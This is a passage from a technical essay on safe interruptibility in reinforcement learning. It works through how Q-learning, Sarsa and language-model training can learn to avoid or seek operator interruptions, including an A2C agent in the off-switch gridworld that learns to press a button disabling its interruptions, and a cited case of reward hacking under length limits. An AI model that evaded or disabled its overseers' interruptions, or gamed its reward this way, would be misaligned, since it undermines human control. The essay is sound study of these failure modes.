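Rewards usually vary, so even an entry with plenty of samples has some noise. Q-learning's target uses the largest estimate in the next state, and the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be too large. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, each estimate is right on average. But the larger of the two is $+1$ three times out of four, so it averages 0.5.

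In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt examined how much damage this can do by having Q-learning play roulette, with 170 ways to bet a dollar and one action that leaves the table. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and leaving is worth nothing, so the learner should leave. After 100,000 rounds of updates to all 171 actions, with learning rate $1/n$ and $\gamma=0.95$, Q-learning valued every bet at more than 22 dollars. A learning rate of $1/n^{0.8}$ brought this down to about 9.60 dollars, which is still far too high. The estimates were all nearly the same, so the overestimation didn't come from a few lucky bets.

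None of van Hasselt's learners was interrupted, but interruptions change how noisy the estimates are when a learner takes their maximum. Suppose the override is "stop", and the robot has stopped so often that it knows the value of stopping precisely. "Drive" has the same true value, but its rewards are normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot has driven $n$ times, the larger of the two estimates exceeds the true value by $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, which is 0.04 after 100 samples. An override with $\theta=0.9$ would leave only 10 of those samples and raise the average overestimate to 0.13, about three times as large.

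This works against the effect of a low starting value. An action the learner has never tried keeps its initial value, however low, but after a few tries it may look better than it is. A robot could first avoid the dock because it has never been allowed to drive there, then overrate it after three lucky trips.

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables and updates one at a time. One table picks the best next action and the other supplies its value, so the same lucky sample cannot both make an action look best and inflate its value. The estimate can then be too low instead of too high. Because each sample updates only one table, a state-action pair that is rarely sampled because of interruptions needs about twice as many samples before both tables reflect it. Double Q-learning therefore corrects the overestimation caused by noise but does not make up for missing data.

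### Averages the learner collects for itself

Even without a maximum, the average of the samples a learner has collected for an action can be biased, because the learner decides when to collect more. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that such averages are biased downward if the learner's selection rule meets two conditions. First, raising an action's average, with all else equal, must never make the rule drop that action ("Exploit"). Second, if the rule doesn't pick an action, that action's past results must not influence which of the others it picks. With only two actions, the first condition is enough.

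The reason is a lopsided kind of correction. If an option's first results are lucky, the learner picks it again, and the new results pull the average back towards the truth. If they are unlucky, the learner turns to something else and the low average stays. Averaged over many runs, the good luck gets corrected and the bad luck doesn't. The bias disappears only if the number of samples of an option doesn't depend on their values. (A person who stops training when the results look good breaks this condition too.)

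The smallest example in the paper has two options that pay 1 or 0, with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ of paying 1. The learner tries each once and then takes one more sample from whichever did better, or from option 1 in a tie. The average for option 1 is then off by

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2 .$$

With both probabilities at one half, this is $-0.0625$.

We can now add an override that forces option 2 in the third round with probability $\theta$. When the override acts, the earlier results don't affect which option is sampled third, so neither average is biased. When it doesn't act, the old formula applies. The bias is therefore $1-\theta$ times what it was, and with $\theta=0.9$ it shrinks from $-0.0625$ to $-0.00625$. Interruptions reduce this error, at least in a run of three rounds, because they remove some of the choices that cause it.

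Interruptions can also prolong the bias in a longer run. If the option that the override never forces has an unlucky start, the learner can correct its low estimate only by choosing it freely, and interruptions leave fewer free choices. In simulations, Nie and colleagues found that the best option's average recovered quickly under an algorithm that favours options with few samples. Under a purely greedy rule, the bias levelled off and persisted because the learner had sometimes settled permanently on a worse option. An override that leaves one choice in ten free would slow the recovery under the first algorithm and would not help the greedy learner recover.

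The theorem covers plain averages of samples from fixed distributions. A Q-value is such an average if $\gamma=0$ and the learning rate is $1/n$. If $\gamma>0$, the targets move as the table changes, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But an unlucky estimate can still make the learner less likely to collect the data that would correct it.

### How one wrong entry spoils others

Q-learning computes each target from another estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. If the best value in a state is too low by 1, every entry that leads there with certainty is eventually too low by $\gamma$. The error may then spread one state further back, where it shrinks to $\gamma^2$, and so on.

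Along a corridor the error therefore fades. In a loop it can build up. Every bet in van Hasselt's roulette leads back to the same state, so the estimates feed on themselves. If taking the maximum adds a steady excess $\delta$, the error $e$ in each bet's value settles where $e=\gamma(e+\delta)$, or

$$e=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta .$$

With $\gamma=0.95$ this is 19 times $\delta$, so an excess of just over a dollar is enough to explain the 22 dollars. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes this mechanism as a positive feedback loop, in which overestimated values spread backwards to other estimates.

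Because targets use the maximum action value in a state, underestimating an action that isn't the best one there doesn't affect value estimates elsewhere. If the best action's value is too low, targets use the runner-up's value instead, and the resulting error is at most the difference between the two. Overestimates have no such limit. This matters for interruptions because the override may prevent the best action, and the learner then passes the value of the action it was forced to take back to earlier states.

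### The two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong call the base policy that collects the most reward under continuing interruptions "int-optimal". Their counterexample to its safety has two states and $\gamma=0.5$. In $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to $s_2$, while $b$ gives 0.9 and stays in $s_1$. In $s_2$, $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives 0, and an interruption forces $b$. In the calculations below, we assume that both actions in $s_2$ lead back to $s_1$.

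Without interruptions the agent should always take $a$. It then earns 1 at every step, which is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$. With interruptions, the trip to $s_2$ often pays nothing. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values of the two states for an agent whose base policy always takes $a$, then

$$v_1=1+\tfrac12 v_2,\qquad v_2=(1-\theta)+\tfrac12 v_1,$$

and so $v_1=2-\tfrac23\theta$. Staying in $s_1$ forever is worth $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$ whatever $\theta$ is, because nobody interrupts the agent there. Staying becomes the better choice once $\theta$ exceeds 0.3. (Orseau and Armstrong only need the case $\theta\ge0.5$, for which they show that always taking $a$ is worth less than 1.75.)

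For $\theta>0.3$, the int-optimal policy takes $b$ in $s_1$ and never returns to $s_2$. If interruptions stopped, it would still earn 1.8 per step instead of the available 2. The running average of this gap stays at 0.2, so the policy fails even the weak test. Because such an agent is never interrupted, an operator who only counted interruptions would find nothing wrong with it.

### Sarsa learns this policy and keeps it

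Langlois and Everitt prove that for any fixed base policy, the values that solve Sarsa's equation are the true values of the policy that the agent executes. These values are therefore correct for what an action is worth if the interruptions continue, and are biased only as estimates of its worth without them.

The table compares the true values with those each algorithm reaches in the two-state environment. The Sarsa columns assume that exploration has died away. The Q-learning column shows temporary values. If the learner started from zeros and has not yet taken $a$ in $s_2$, the other three entries settle at the values shown.

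| Entry | True value without interruptions | Q-learning before any sample of $a$ in $s_2$ | Sarsa, $\theta=0.9$ | Sarsa, $\theta\to1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q(s_1,a)$ | 2 | 1.45 | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| $Q(s_1,b)$ | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| $Q(s_2,a)$ | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| $Q(s_2,b)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The Q-learner's table differs from Sarsa's limit only in the entry for $a$ in $s_2$. Sarsa has learned that $a$ is a good action there, but its estimate for going to $s_2$ is based on the forced action $b$, worth 0.9. The Q-learner uses the maximum over actions in $s_2$, which would give the right answer if it had learned the value of $a$ there. Because it hasn't, the maximum is also 0.9. Both learners therefore prefer to stay in $s_1$, by the same margin.

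The Q-learner's preference becomes correct once it has tried $a$ in $s_2$ often enough, but a Sarsa learner can start with the correct preference and lose it with more training. At $\theta=0.2$, the Sarsa learner's values in $s_1$ are about 1.87 for $a$ and 1.83 for $b$, which is the correct order. If $\theta$ rises during training, as the theorems require, the order reverses at 0.3 and stays reversed.

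However, the bias in Sarsa persists only while the interruptions do. If they stop and the learner in the last column keeps learning at a rate of 0.5, the target for $a$ in $s_1$ rises to 1.95, because the next action is now usually $a$. Two trips to $s_2$ raise its estimate from 1.45 to 1.70 and then to 1.825, above the value of staying. The Q-learner with the missing entry takes longer to recover after interruptions stop, because it still has to learn the value of $a$ in $s_2$.

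### A Q-learner that avoids interruptions

The usual account, that Q-learners don't learn to avoid interruption, is true in the limit but can fail earlier in training. Åslund (2018), in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the account with the textbook example of a walk along a cliff, where Q-learning keeps close to the edge and Sarsa keeps its distance. He concludes that if the cliff is a zone in which the agent gets interrupted, a Sarsa agent would avoid interruption "while a Q-learner would not". The worked calculation below, which is not a published result, uses the two-state environment to show how the account can fail.

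Let the base policy be $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$, so it picks the lower-valued action 5% of the time. Let $\theta=0.9$ and the learning rate be 0.5, with the table starting at zero.

The bias begins at the first visit to $s_2$, when both Q-values there are 0. An uninterrupted agent would pick either action with equal probability, but an agent subject to interruption takes $b$ with probability 0.95. Action $b$ gives no reward, but it leads back to $s_1$, where the learner has already received reward, so $Q(s_2,b)$ rises above zero. From then on, $b$ is the greedy action in $s_2$, so the base policy favours the same action as the override. The agent now takes $a$ only if it escapes the interruption and explores, which has probability $0.1\times0.05=0.005$ per visit. The chance that this never happens in 60 consecutive visits is about three in four.

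Meanwhile the other entries settle. Staying in $s_1$ gives $Q(s_1,b)=0.9+0.5\times1.8=1.8$. The forced action gives $Q(s_2,b)=0+0.5\times1.8=0.9$. Going to $s_2$ gives

$$Q(s_1,a)=1+0.5\times\max(0,\,0.9)=1.45 .$$

The learner prefers to stay in $s_1$. It has tried three of the four state-action pairs, but all four of its value estimates are too low. The estimate for the untried pair is too low by 2, $Q(s_1,a)$ by 0.55, and the other two by 0.1 each. Each individual update was correct, and each of the three estimates with data is exactly right given the others.

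To find out that it is wrong, the learner needs a sample of $a$ in $s_2$. From $s_1$ it goes to $s_2$ with probability 0.05, since $a$ is now the lower-valued action. Once there it carries out $a$ with probability 0.005. The product is 0.00025, so the first useful sample takes 4,000 visits to $s_1$ on average. Without interruptions the second factor is 0.05 instead, and the wait is 400 visits. In general it is

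$$\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2(1-\theta)} ,$$

with one factor of $\varepsilon/2$ for leaving $s_1$ and another for acting against the greedy choice in $s_2$. With $\theta=0.99$ the wait grows to 40,000 visits, and with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\theta=0.9$ to 400,000.

One sample isn't enough. For the learner to prefer going to $s_2$, it needs $1+0.5\,Q(s_2,a)>1.8$, so $Q(s_2,a)$ has to exceed 1.6. Each sample has the target $1+0.5\times1.8=1.9$ and moves the entry halfway there:

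$$0\;\to\;0.95\;\to\;1.425\;\to\;1.6625 .$$

It takes three samples, but the second and third arrive much sooner than the first. After one sample, $Q(s_2,a)$ is 0.95, above the 0.9 for $b$, so $a$ becomes the greedy action in $s_2$ and the agent takes it unless the override or exploration changes its action. The chance of taking $a$ on each visit to $s_2$ rises from 0.005 to 0.095, and each further sample takes about 210 visits to $s_1$. A few more trips then bring $Q(s_1,a)$ up to date.

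The preference reverses after a total of about 4,500 visits to $s_1$, compared with about 500 for a learner in the same position without interruptions. Until then, the Q-learner stays in $s_1$, like the int-optimal policy, except when it explores. Apart from exploration, the shortfall is the same 0.2.

As in the corridor, an uninterrupted learner can fall into the same trap. Here interruptions raise the probability of taking $b$ on the first visit to $s_2$ from 50% to 95% and make escaping take about ten times longer. The starting value and bootstrapping produce the whole effect. Random rewards play no part, because every reward in this environment is fixed.

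### Slower learning rates, and deleting the interrupted steps

A constant learning rate of 0.5 is convenient for arithmetic but doesn't satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorems. A rate of $1/n$ on the $n$-th visit to each pair does, and here it makes matters worse. Start again from the settled table. The first sample of $a$ in $s_2$ now has a rate of 1 and takes that entry straight to 1.9, so one sample suffices there. But by then the agent has made about 200 trips to $s_2$, and $Q(s_1,a)$ is an average of 200 old targets of 1.45. New targets are 1.95. The average passes 1.8 when

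$$\frac{200\times1.45+1.95\,m}{200+m}>1.8 ,$$

which needs about 470 more trips. At one trip in every 20 visits, that is another 9,300 visits to $s_1$. The total comes to roughly 13,000, three times as many as with the constant rate. This environment has no noise for a shrinking rate to average out, only an old mistake for it to preserve.

The learner could ignore the steps on which it was overridden. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this is harmless in their setting, because the override acts before the environment responds, so deleting a step doesn't favour one outcome over another. In the two-state example it helps a little. The forced visits no longer raise $Q(s_2,b)$, and both entries in $s_2$ stay at 0 until the agent makes its first free choice there, after about 200 visits to $s_1$. Half the time it picks $a$ and avoids the long wait. Otherwise it picks $b$ and faces the same wait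 of 4,000 visits as before.

What gets deleted matters a good deal. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to one worth 0, for an average of 5, and interruptions happen only in the good state. If deleting each interrupted visit, along with the transition that led to it, removes 90% of the arrivals in the good state, that state makes up only 1 in 11 of the remaining cases, and the estimated average drops to about 0.9. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* makes this point about deleting every history that contains an interruption. In its example, the bias remains even when the agent visits every state infinitely often, whereas a Q-learner that keeps its interrupted data is biased only temporarily.

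### Choosing a better starting value

The problem in the two-state example comes from starting $Q(s_2,a)$ at 0, so a different starting value should remove it. Suppose $Q(s_2,a)$ starts at 2, its true value, and the other entries start at 0. Suppose also that the agent is interrupted on every visit to $s_2$, so $Q(s_2,a)$ never changes. The target for $a$ in $s_1$ is then $1+0.5\times2=2$ from the beginning. With a learning rate of 0.5, successive trips take $Q(s_1,a)$ to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. After at most four trips, the agent prefers going to $s_2$, even though it has never carried out $a$ there. Any starting value above 1.6 also works, though values close to 1.6 need more trips.

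A less obvious way to get the same result is to subtract 1 from every reward in the environment. This lowers all values by $1/(1-\gamma)=2$ and leaves the best policy unchanged. The true value of $a$ in $s_2$ is now 0, so a table of zeros starts with the correct value for that entry. If one designer describes a task with rewards and another describes the same task with penalties, the first can therefore get a learner that avoids interruptions for thousands of steps and the second a learner that never avoids them, even if neither designer thought about starting values.

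This suggests starting every entry high, so that the learner assumes the best about whatever it hasn't been allowed to try. But an interruption also prevents the learner from finding out that an action is worse than it assumed. Orseau and Armstrong set out to build agents that will not learn to "prevent (or seek!)" interruptions, and a value that starts too high leads the learner to seek them.

For example, suppose the reward for $b$ in $s_1$ is 1.2 instead of 0.9. Staying in $s_1$ is now worth 2.4, while going to $s_2$ is worth only 2.1 even without interruptions, so the agent should stay. But suppose $Q(s_2,a)$ starts at 10. Once $Q(s_1,a)$ has been updated to match, it equals $1+0.5\times10=6$, and the agent goes to $s_2$ whenever it can. It keeps doing so until $Q(s_2,a)$ falls below 2.8, the point at which going to $s_2$ looks no better than staying. With a learning rate of 0.5, and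 with $Q(s_1,a)$ updated to match after each change, successive samples of $a$ in $s_2$ lower $Q(s_2,a)$ to 7, 5.1, 4.0, 3.2 and 2.76.

The agent therefore needs five samples, which it collects in about five trips if it is never interrupted. At $\theta=0.9$ it takes more than 50 trips, and at $\theta=0.99$ more than 500, because the override keeps replacing the one action that would show the agent its estimate is too high. Meanwhile, the agent keeps returning to the state in which it gets interrupted. It is seeking a reward that doesn't exist, but an operator watching it would have a hard time telling this apart from seeking interruptions.

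## Does it matter whether an interruption overrides an action or ends the episode?

In the examples so far, the agent carries on after an interruption and keeps collecting data, as the theorems assume. Many real interruptions end the run instead. For example, an operator hits the emergency stop, carries the robot back to its charger and starts a new episode (a new run from a starting state). The learner must then assign a value to the state where the old run stopped, and the wrong choice permanently biases even Q-learning.

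### The value of the next state

Suppose a step takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$. Q-learning's target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') & \text{if the run continues,}\\ r & \text{if the episode ends.}\end{cases}$$

After an override, the run continues. The forced action leads to some next state, and the target includes that state's value as usual. The target should leave that value out when the run really ends, such as when a robot rolls off the dock and breaks, because the robot will never collect another reward. Problems arise when the training software also records an operator's stop as a real ending, because this sets the value of everything after the stop to zero.

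Take an environment that pays a reward of 1 at every step, with $\gamma=0.99$. The true value is 100. If an operator ends the episode after each step with probability 0.01, and the software treats this as a real ending, the learned value satisfies

$$V=1+0.99\times0.99\,V,\qquad V=\frac{1}{1-0.9801}\approx50 .$$

Ending the episode with probability $p$ at each step has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-p)$. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 100 without interruptions. It falls to 91 if $p$ is one in a thousand, and to 9.2 if $p$ is one in ten.

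More training does not remove this bias. The maximum over next actions in Q-learning's target protects it from forced actions. When an interruption ends the episode, however, the target is just the reward $r$, with no maximum. The convergence theorem still applies, but to a different MDP in which the operator's interruptions are part of the environment.

Cuts that strike everywhere equally often make the learner short-sighted. Cuts that depend on the state teach it to avoid places. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, suppose the interruption ends the episode with probability $\theta$ whenever the agent arrives in $s_2$, instead of forcing $b$ there. With $\theta=0.9$, Q-learning converges to a value of 1.8 for staying in $s_1$ and

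$$Q(s_1,a)=1+0.5\times0.1\times1.9\approx1.1$$

for going to $s_2$. It stays in $s_1$ forever, however long it trains. The preference reverses at a $\theta$ of about 0.16, whereas Sarsa, the unsafe algorithm, held out until 0.3 under overrides.

Zero isn't a neutral value either. In the variant where staying gives a reward of 1.2 and is the right choice, subtracting 2 from every reward makes staying forever worth $-1.6$ and gives going to $s_2$ a true value of $-1.9$. But with $\theta=0.9$ the learner values going at about $-1.08$, because the episode will probably end there and spare it the later penalties. It therefore seeks out the interruption. A bad starting value could produce the same behaviour, but enough samples would correct it, whereas here every new sample reinforces the mistake.

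Pronovost and colleagues ran into this problem while fine-tuning a pretrained policy under an expert's emergency stop. They kept the fine-tuning reward at zero, so the task gave the policy no reason to change. But when they recorded each stop as a true end of the episode, the policy learned to avoid interventions, drifted from the pretrained policy it was meant to stay close to, and its success rate collapsed. They now let the episode end but keep the value of the next state in the update.

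### Bootstrapping at the cut

That remedy comes from work on time limits. Researchers usually restart a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps so that it sees more varied situations. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input, because the value of a state depends on it. If the limit only serves training, the learner should treat the last state as one from which the run would have continued:

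$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[G_{t:T}+\gamma^{T-t}v_\pi(S_T)\mid S_t=s\bigr].$$

Here $G_{t:T}$ is the discounted reward collected before the limit $T$, and $v_\pi(S_T)$ stands in for the reward that would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* calls this partial-episode bootstrapping and notes that it suits any early stop the environment didn't cause. An operator's interruption is one such stop.

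Their smallest experiment uses a grid with a reward of 50 at one goal and 20 at another. Each move subtracts 1, and episodes stop after three steps. They trained tabular Q-learning until it converged. The version that treated time-outs as endings still always headed for the nearer goal, as expected from the arithmetic above, while the corrected version headed for the better one.

The next experiments used PPO, a method that adjusts a neural-network policy using learned value estimates. Pardo and colleagues trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d, in episodes limited to 300 steps, then tested them for up to a million steps. The corrected learner did significantly better than ordinary PPO. Even with training episodes of 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, a ball pushes a cube to one target after another.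 Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and the correction gave a large advantage in 1,000-step tests.

Mislabelled time-outs also make old data misleading. Many learners store past steps and train on them repeatedly. How often a state coincides with a time-out depends on how the agent behaved when it collected the step, so stored steps become outdated as the policy changes. In a grid task with a 200-step limit, averaged over 30 runs, a larger store made ordinary Q-learning much worse but hardly affected Q-learning with the correction.

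*rl-triton* (2026), a library for computing these estimates on graphics processors, sets the next-state value to zero when an episode really ends and uses a separately supplied value when it is cut off. According to *rl-triton*, the next stored value can't be used in the second case because it belongs to the start of another episode.

### No data from beyond the cut

The correction fixes the formula but adds no data about what would have happened after the interruption. Suppose an operator ends the episode every time the robot reaches the dock. The robot never acts there, so its Q-values for the dock keep their starting values. If those are zero, the corrected target is $r+\gamma\times0$, the same as the uncorrected one.

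Pardo and colleagues accept that their method needs reliable predictions and therefore enough exploration, and they suggest randomising the starting states. This would help the robot if someone could start it on the dock and let it continue from there, but the operator was trying to prevent that.

When the cuts are not certain, the correction restores the right limit. In the two-state example with $\theta=0.9$, the agent is free to act on one in ten arrivals in $s_2$. It eventually learns the value of $a$ there, and $Q(s_1,a)$ rises to 2. If each new episode starts in $s_1$, the corrected learner sees the same data as one that is overridden and deletes the forced steps. A learner that keeps the forced steps also gets samples of the forced action and its consequences. These can be useful, though in this example they made $b$ look attractive.

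A different approach is to run episodes past their nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this until the discounted reward still missing is guaranteed to be smaller than a chosen tolerance. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the missing part below 1 takes about 460 extra steps. This works for an arbitrary time limit in a simulator, but not for an emergency stop.

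### Language models that run out of room

The same question now arises at large scale in training language models. A model writes an answer to, for example, a mathematics problem one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and a program checks the final result and gives a reward. Because answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens, trainers set a length limit. An answer that reaches the limit has no final result to check, so by default it counts as wrong. The researchers below study this truncation to make training cheaper and more stable. They have measured how cutting episodes short affects a learner, although they do not study safe interruptibility and a length limit isn't a supervisor.

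Many of them use a method called GRPO or a close relative. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method makes those with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely. It keeps no value estimates, so it cannot bootstrap when an answer is cut short.

Truncation can stop learning entirely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a first run on a simple arithmetic puzzle in which a 256-token limit cut off every answer, so nothing could be scored. With 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers ran over, and the reward climbed to 2.96 out of roughly 3. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) proves more generally that if every answer in a group stops before its only result, the correctness signal is zero. Packing several problems into one answer avoids this, because results completed before the cut still count. If four attempts at three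 problems get 0, 1, 2 and 1 right before running out of tokens, the method can still reward the third attempt more than the first.

### Shorter answers

Milder truncation pushes the model towards brevity. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, write the average reward as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,p(x)\,\bar r(x)\,\bigr],$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of finishing an answer to question $x$ within the limit and $\bar r(x)$ is the accuracy of the finished answers. A model can raise its reward by being right more often or simply by finishing more often. For example, a model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right scores 0.42. If it hurries, finishes 95% and gets only 60% of them right, it scores 0.57.

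Something like this happened in their training. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 40% of answers ran over at first. In the first 100 steps overall accuracy rose, but the accuracy of finished answers fell sharply, and the early gain came mainly from fewer cuts. (The fall may overstate the damage. If the newly finished answers were mostly to harder questions, the average would drop even if no single answer got worse.)

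The model's answers stayed shorter when it was tested with a higher limit. When He and colleagues gave it 32,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, at about the same accuracy. *PAEC* (2026) describes a similar adaptation under a limit of 3,072 tokens, where about a tenth of answers ran over at first and fewer did as training went on.

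Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that accuracy falls again when answers get very long. Doubling the test limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens didn't change this pattern, so truncation alone doesn't explain the decline. Under the distinction Pardo and colleagues make, a model that learns to fit within a limit has learned the task if users will face the same limit. Its brevity is a distortion if the limit exists only to save money during training, because the model has then adapted to a constraint that won't apply in use.

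The effect also seems reversible. He and colleagues trained one model with a 16,000-token limit from the start and another with an 8,000-token limit for the first 540 steps and 16,000 afterwards. The second model's answers grew longer and more accurate as soon as the limit was raised. It caught up within about 500 steps, with both models scoring around 60% on AIME 2024, and the schedule saved about 100 hours of training.

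Luo, Tan and colleagues followed a similar schedule to train DeepScaleR, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimate that training with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens throughout would have taken at least 70,000 GPU-hours, whereas their run took 3,800. According to the model's page, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 22.9% to 33% in 1,040 steps at 8,000 tokens, and then to 43% by step 1,520 at 16,000. In a last stage at 24,000 tokens, it rose from 38% to 43%. Early truncation therefore didn't prevent later gains, but because Luo and colleagues ran no comparison with a fixed limit, we can't tell how much it harmed training, if at all.

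### Ignoring the answers that ran over

Trainers can also leave truncated answers out of the update, which is called masking or overlong filtering. *DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising a sound answer for its length confuses the model. In its experiments, which start from a 32-billion-parameter base model, masking raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. Later, adding a penalty that grows with length between 16,384 tokens and the hard limit of 20,480 raised the score from 38 to 41. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, but six points on this test still amount to only about two problems.

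He and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared three treatments at the 8,000-token limit:

| Treatment of truncated answers | Share of answers cut | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall training accuracy | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Falls | Drops sharply at first | Rises | Same |
| Count in the group average, but don't update on them | In between | Drops sharply at first | Rises | Same |
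| Leave out entirely | Rises | Rises | Falls | Same |

Leaving out the truncated answers improved the finished ones but made more answers exceed the length limit. He et al. call this "a form of reward hacking". It probably happens because finished wrong answers are penalised, which makes similar answers less likely, while unfinished answers go unpenalised. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce answers that never finish. This is the language-model version of the bias from deleting interrupted histories.

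The disagreement with *DAPO* may be due to the starting model, since He and colleagues began with one that already wrote long chains of reasoning. The token limit also matters. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with penalties as the limit rose from 8,000 to 16,000 and 24,000 tokens. The benefit of masking shrank at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. When tested with 64,000 tokens, the model trained with penalties wrote shorter answers and still did better, especially at coding. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests that masking matters less at high limits because the answers it removes there are mostly unproductive, and the model would learn little from them.

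A compromise is to mask only some of the interrupted episodes. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, leaves repetitive and incorrect answers unmasked and masks only a set proportion of the rest. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined. Partial masking led to higher final performance than full masking or no masking.

### Overriding a language model instead

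Some trainers override the model when it runs long, so that it can still answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) call these overrides "interruptions". At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, the software inserts a sentence saying that time is up, and the model then writes its final answer. The checker can score this complete answer, instead of the episode automatically counting as a failure.

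In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, replacing these overrides with a length penalty brought no improvement. All the tested variants reached about the same final accuracy, so the comparison gives no strong reason to prefer either method. The overrides also don't make the learner indifferent to interruption, because the reward still depends on what the model writes after the interruption, so reasoning that reaches a result in time gets a higher reward.

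Even with overrides, the final answer can exceed the length limit and be truncated. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with 10 to 15% of answers truncated typically became unstable, and their performance didn't recover without intervention. In their stable runs on the same model, fewer than 5% of answers were truncated for more than 90% of training. They treat a high truncation rate as a warning sign. It may not be the cause of the instability, because a model that is already deteriorating may also start to write longer answers.

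A method that keeps value estimates can learn from unfinished answers. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) extends PPO's usual estimate to partial answers and updates the model while it is still writing. This is the closest counterpart to bootstrapping at a cut, and it too depends on how well the learner can predict text it hasn't produced.

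## What have experiments with interrupted learners found?

The theorems predict that an interrupted Q-learner ends up indifferent to interruptions, but the two-state example suggests it may avoid them for thousands of steps first. Several groups have trained interrupted learners, including many neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. Most of their results concern the end of training, though a few also show what happened during it.

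### The off-switch gridworld

The best-known test is the off-switch environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent has to cross a small warehouse to reach a goal. The direct path goes through a narrow corridor, where one cell interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends. A button away from that path turns the interruptions off.

The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An interrupted episode therefore scores −100. An agent that ignores the button averages less than −25, because half of its episodes score −100 and the rest less than 50. Pressing the button costs a few extra steps and makes the goal certain, so an agent that maximises reward will press it. The researchers wanted an agent that doesn't. They therefore kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which equals the reward in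 episodes without an interruption. (They describe it as an imperfect stand-in for safe interruptibility.)

The researchers trained two learners, Rainbow and A2C, with small neural networks. Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning. A2C adjusts its policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. Each learner trained for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds, and they dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, in line with the theory.

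Both scores are plotted over the whole of training, but it is hard to infer from them what the base policy had learned at each stage. Rainbow's exploration rate falls linearly from 100% to 1% over the first 900,000 steps, so halfway through that period about half of its actions are still random. A poor score at that point may be due to exploration rather than wrong values. The two behaviours also differ by only 4 points per episode on the hidden score. Dropping the worst runs made the averages less noisy, since A2C sometimes collapses, but it could also have removed any runs in which interruptions had kept a learner from finding the goal.

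### Which action the learner records

Rainbow ignored the button only after a small change to its code. When the override replaces the agent's "left" with "up", which leaves the agent where it is, the learner has to record "up", because recording "left" would teach it that going left doesn't work.

Suppose the rest of the journey from the next cell is worth 40, $\gamma=0.99$, and an interrupted agent spends 95 steps in the cell. If the learner records the executed action, only successful moves count as samples of "left", so the value of "left" is $-1+0.99\times40=38.6$. The 95 steps against the wall count as samples of "up", and correctly show that "up" doesn't move the agent.

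If the learner records the proposed action instead, one interrupted and one free episode together give 96 samples of "left", of which 95 show no movement. Ignoring the time limit, the value of "left" then settles where

$$q=\tfrac{1}{96}(-1+0.99\times40)+\tfrac{95}{96}(-1+0.99\,q),$$

which is about −29. This is too low even for an agent that expects to be interrupted, whose true average from that cell is about −11, because each interrupted episode contributes 95 failures and each free one a single success. The maximum in Q-learning's target offers no protection, since every action in the cell appears to fail in the same way. Such a learner has good reason to press the button, and more training would only confirm it.

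A learner that records the action it proposed, rather than the one executed, treats the override as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes use this deliberately. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment in which the agent can drink whisky for 5 points, after which 90% of its actions are random, and the designer wants the agent to take this override into account. Q-learning that records executed actions drinks the whisky, because it values the path to the goal as if it could still walk straight. If it recorded its proposed actions, it would learn to avoid the whisky. The same algorithm can handle both kinds of override correctly, but only if someone decides in advance which kind each environment contains.

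Another setting matters just as much. Rainbow normally uses targets that span several steps. A two-step target is

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+2},a'),$$

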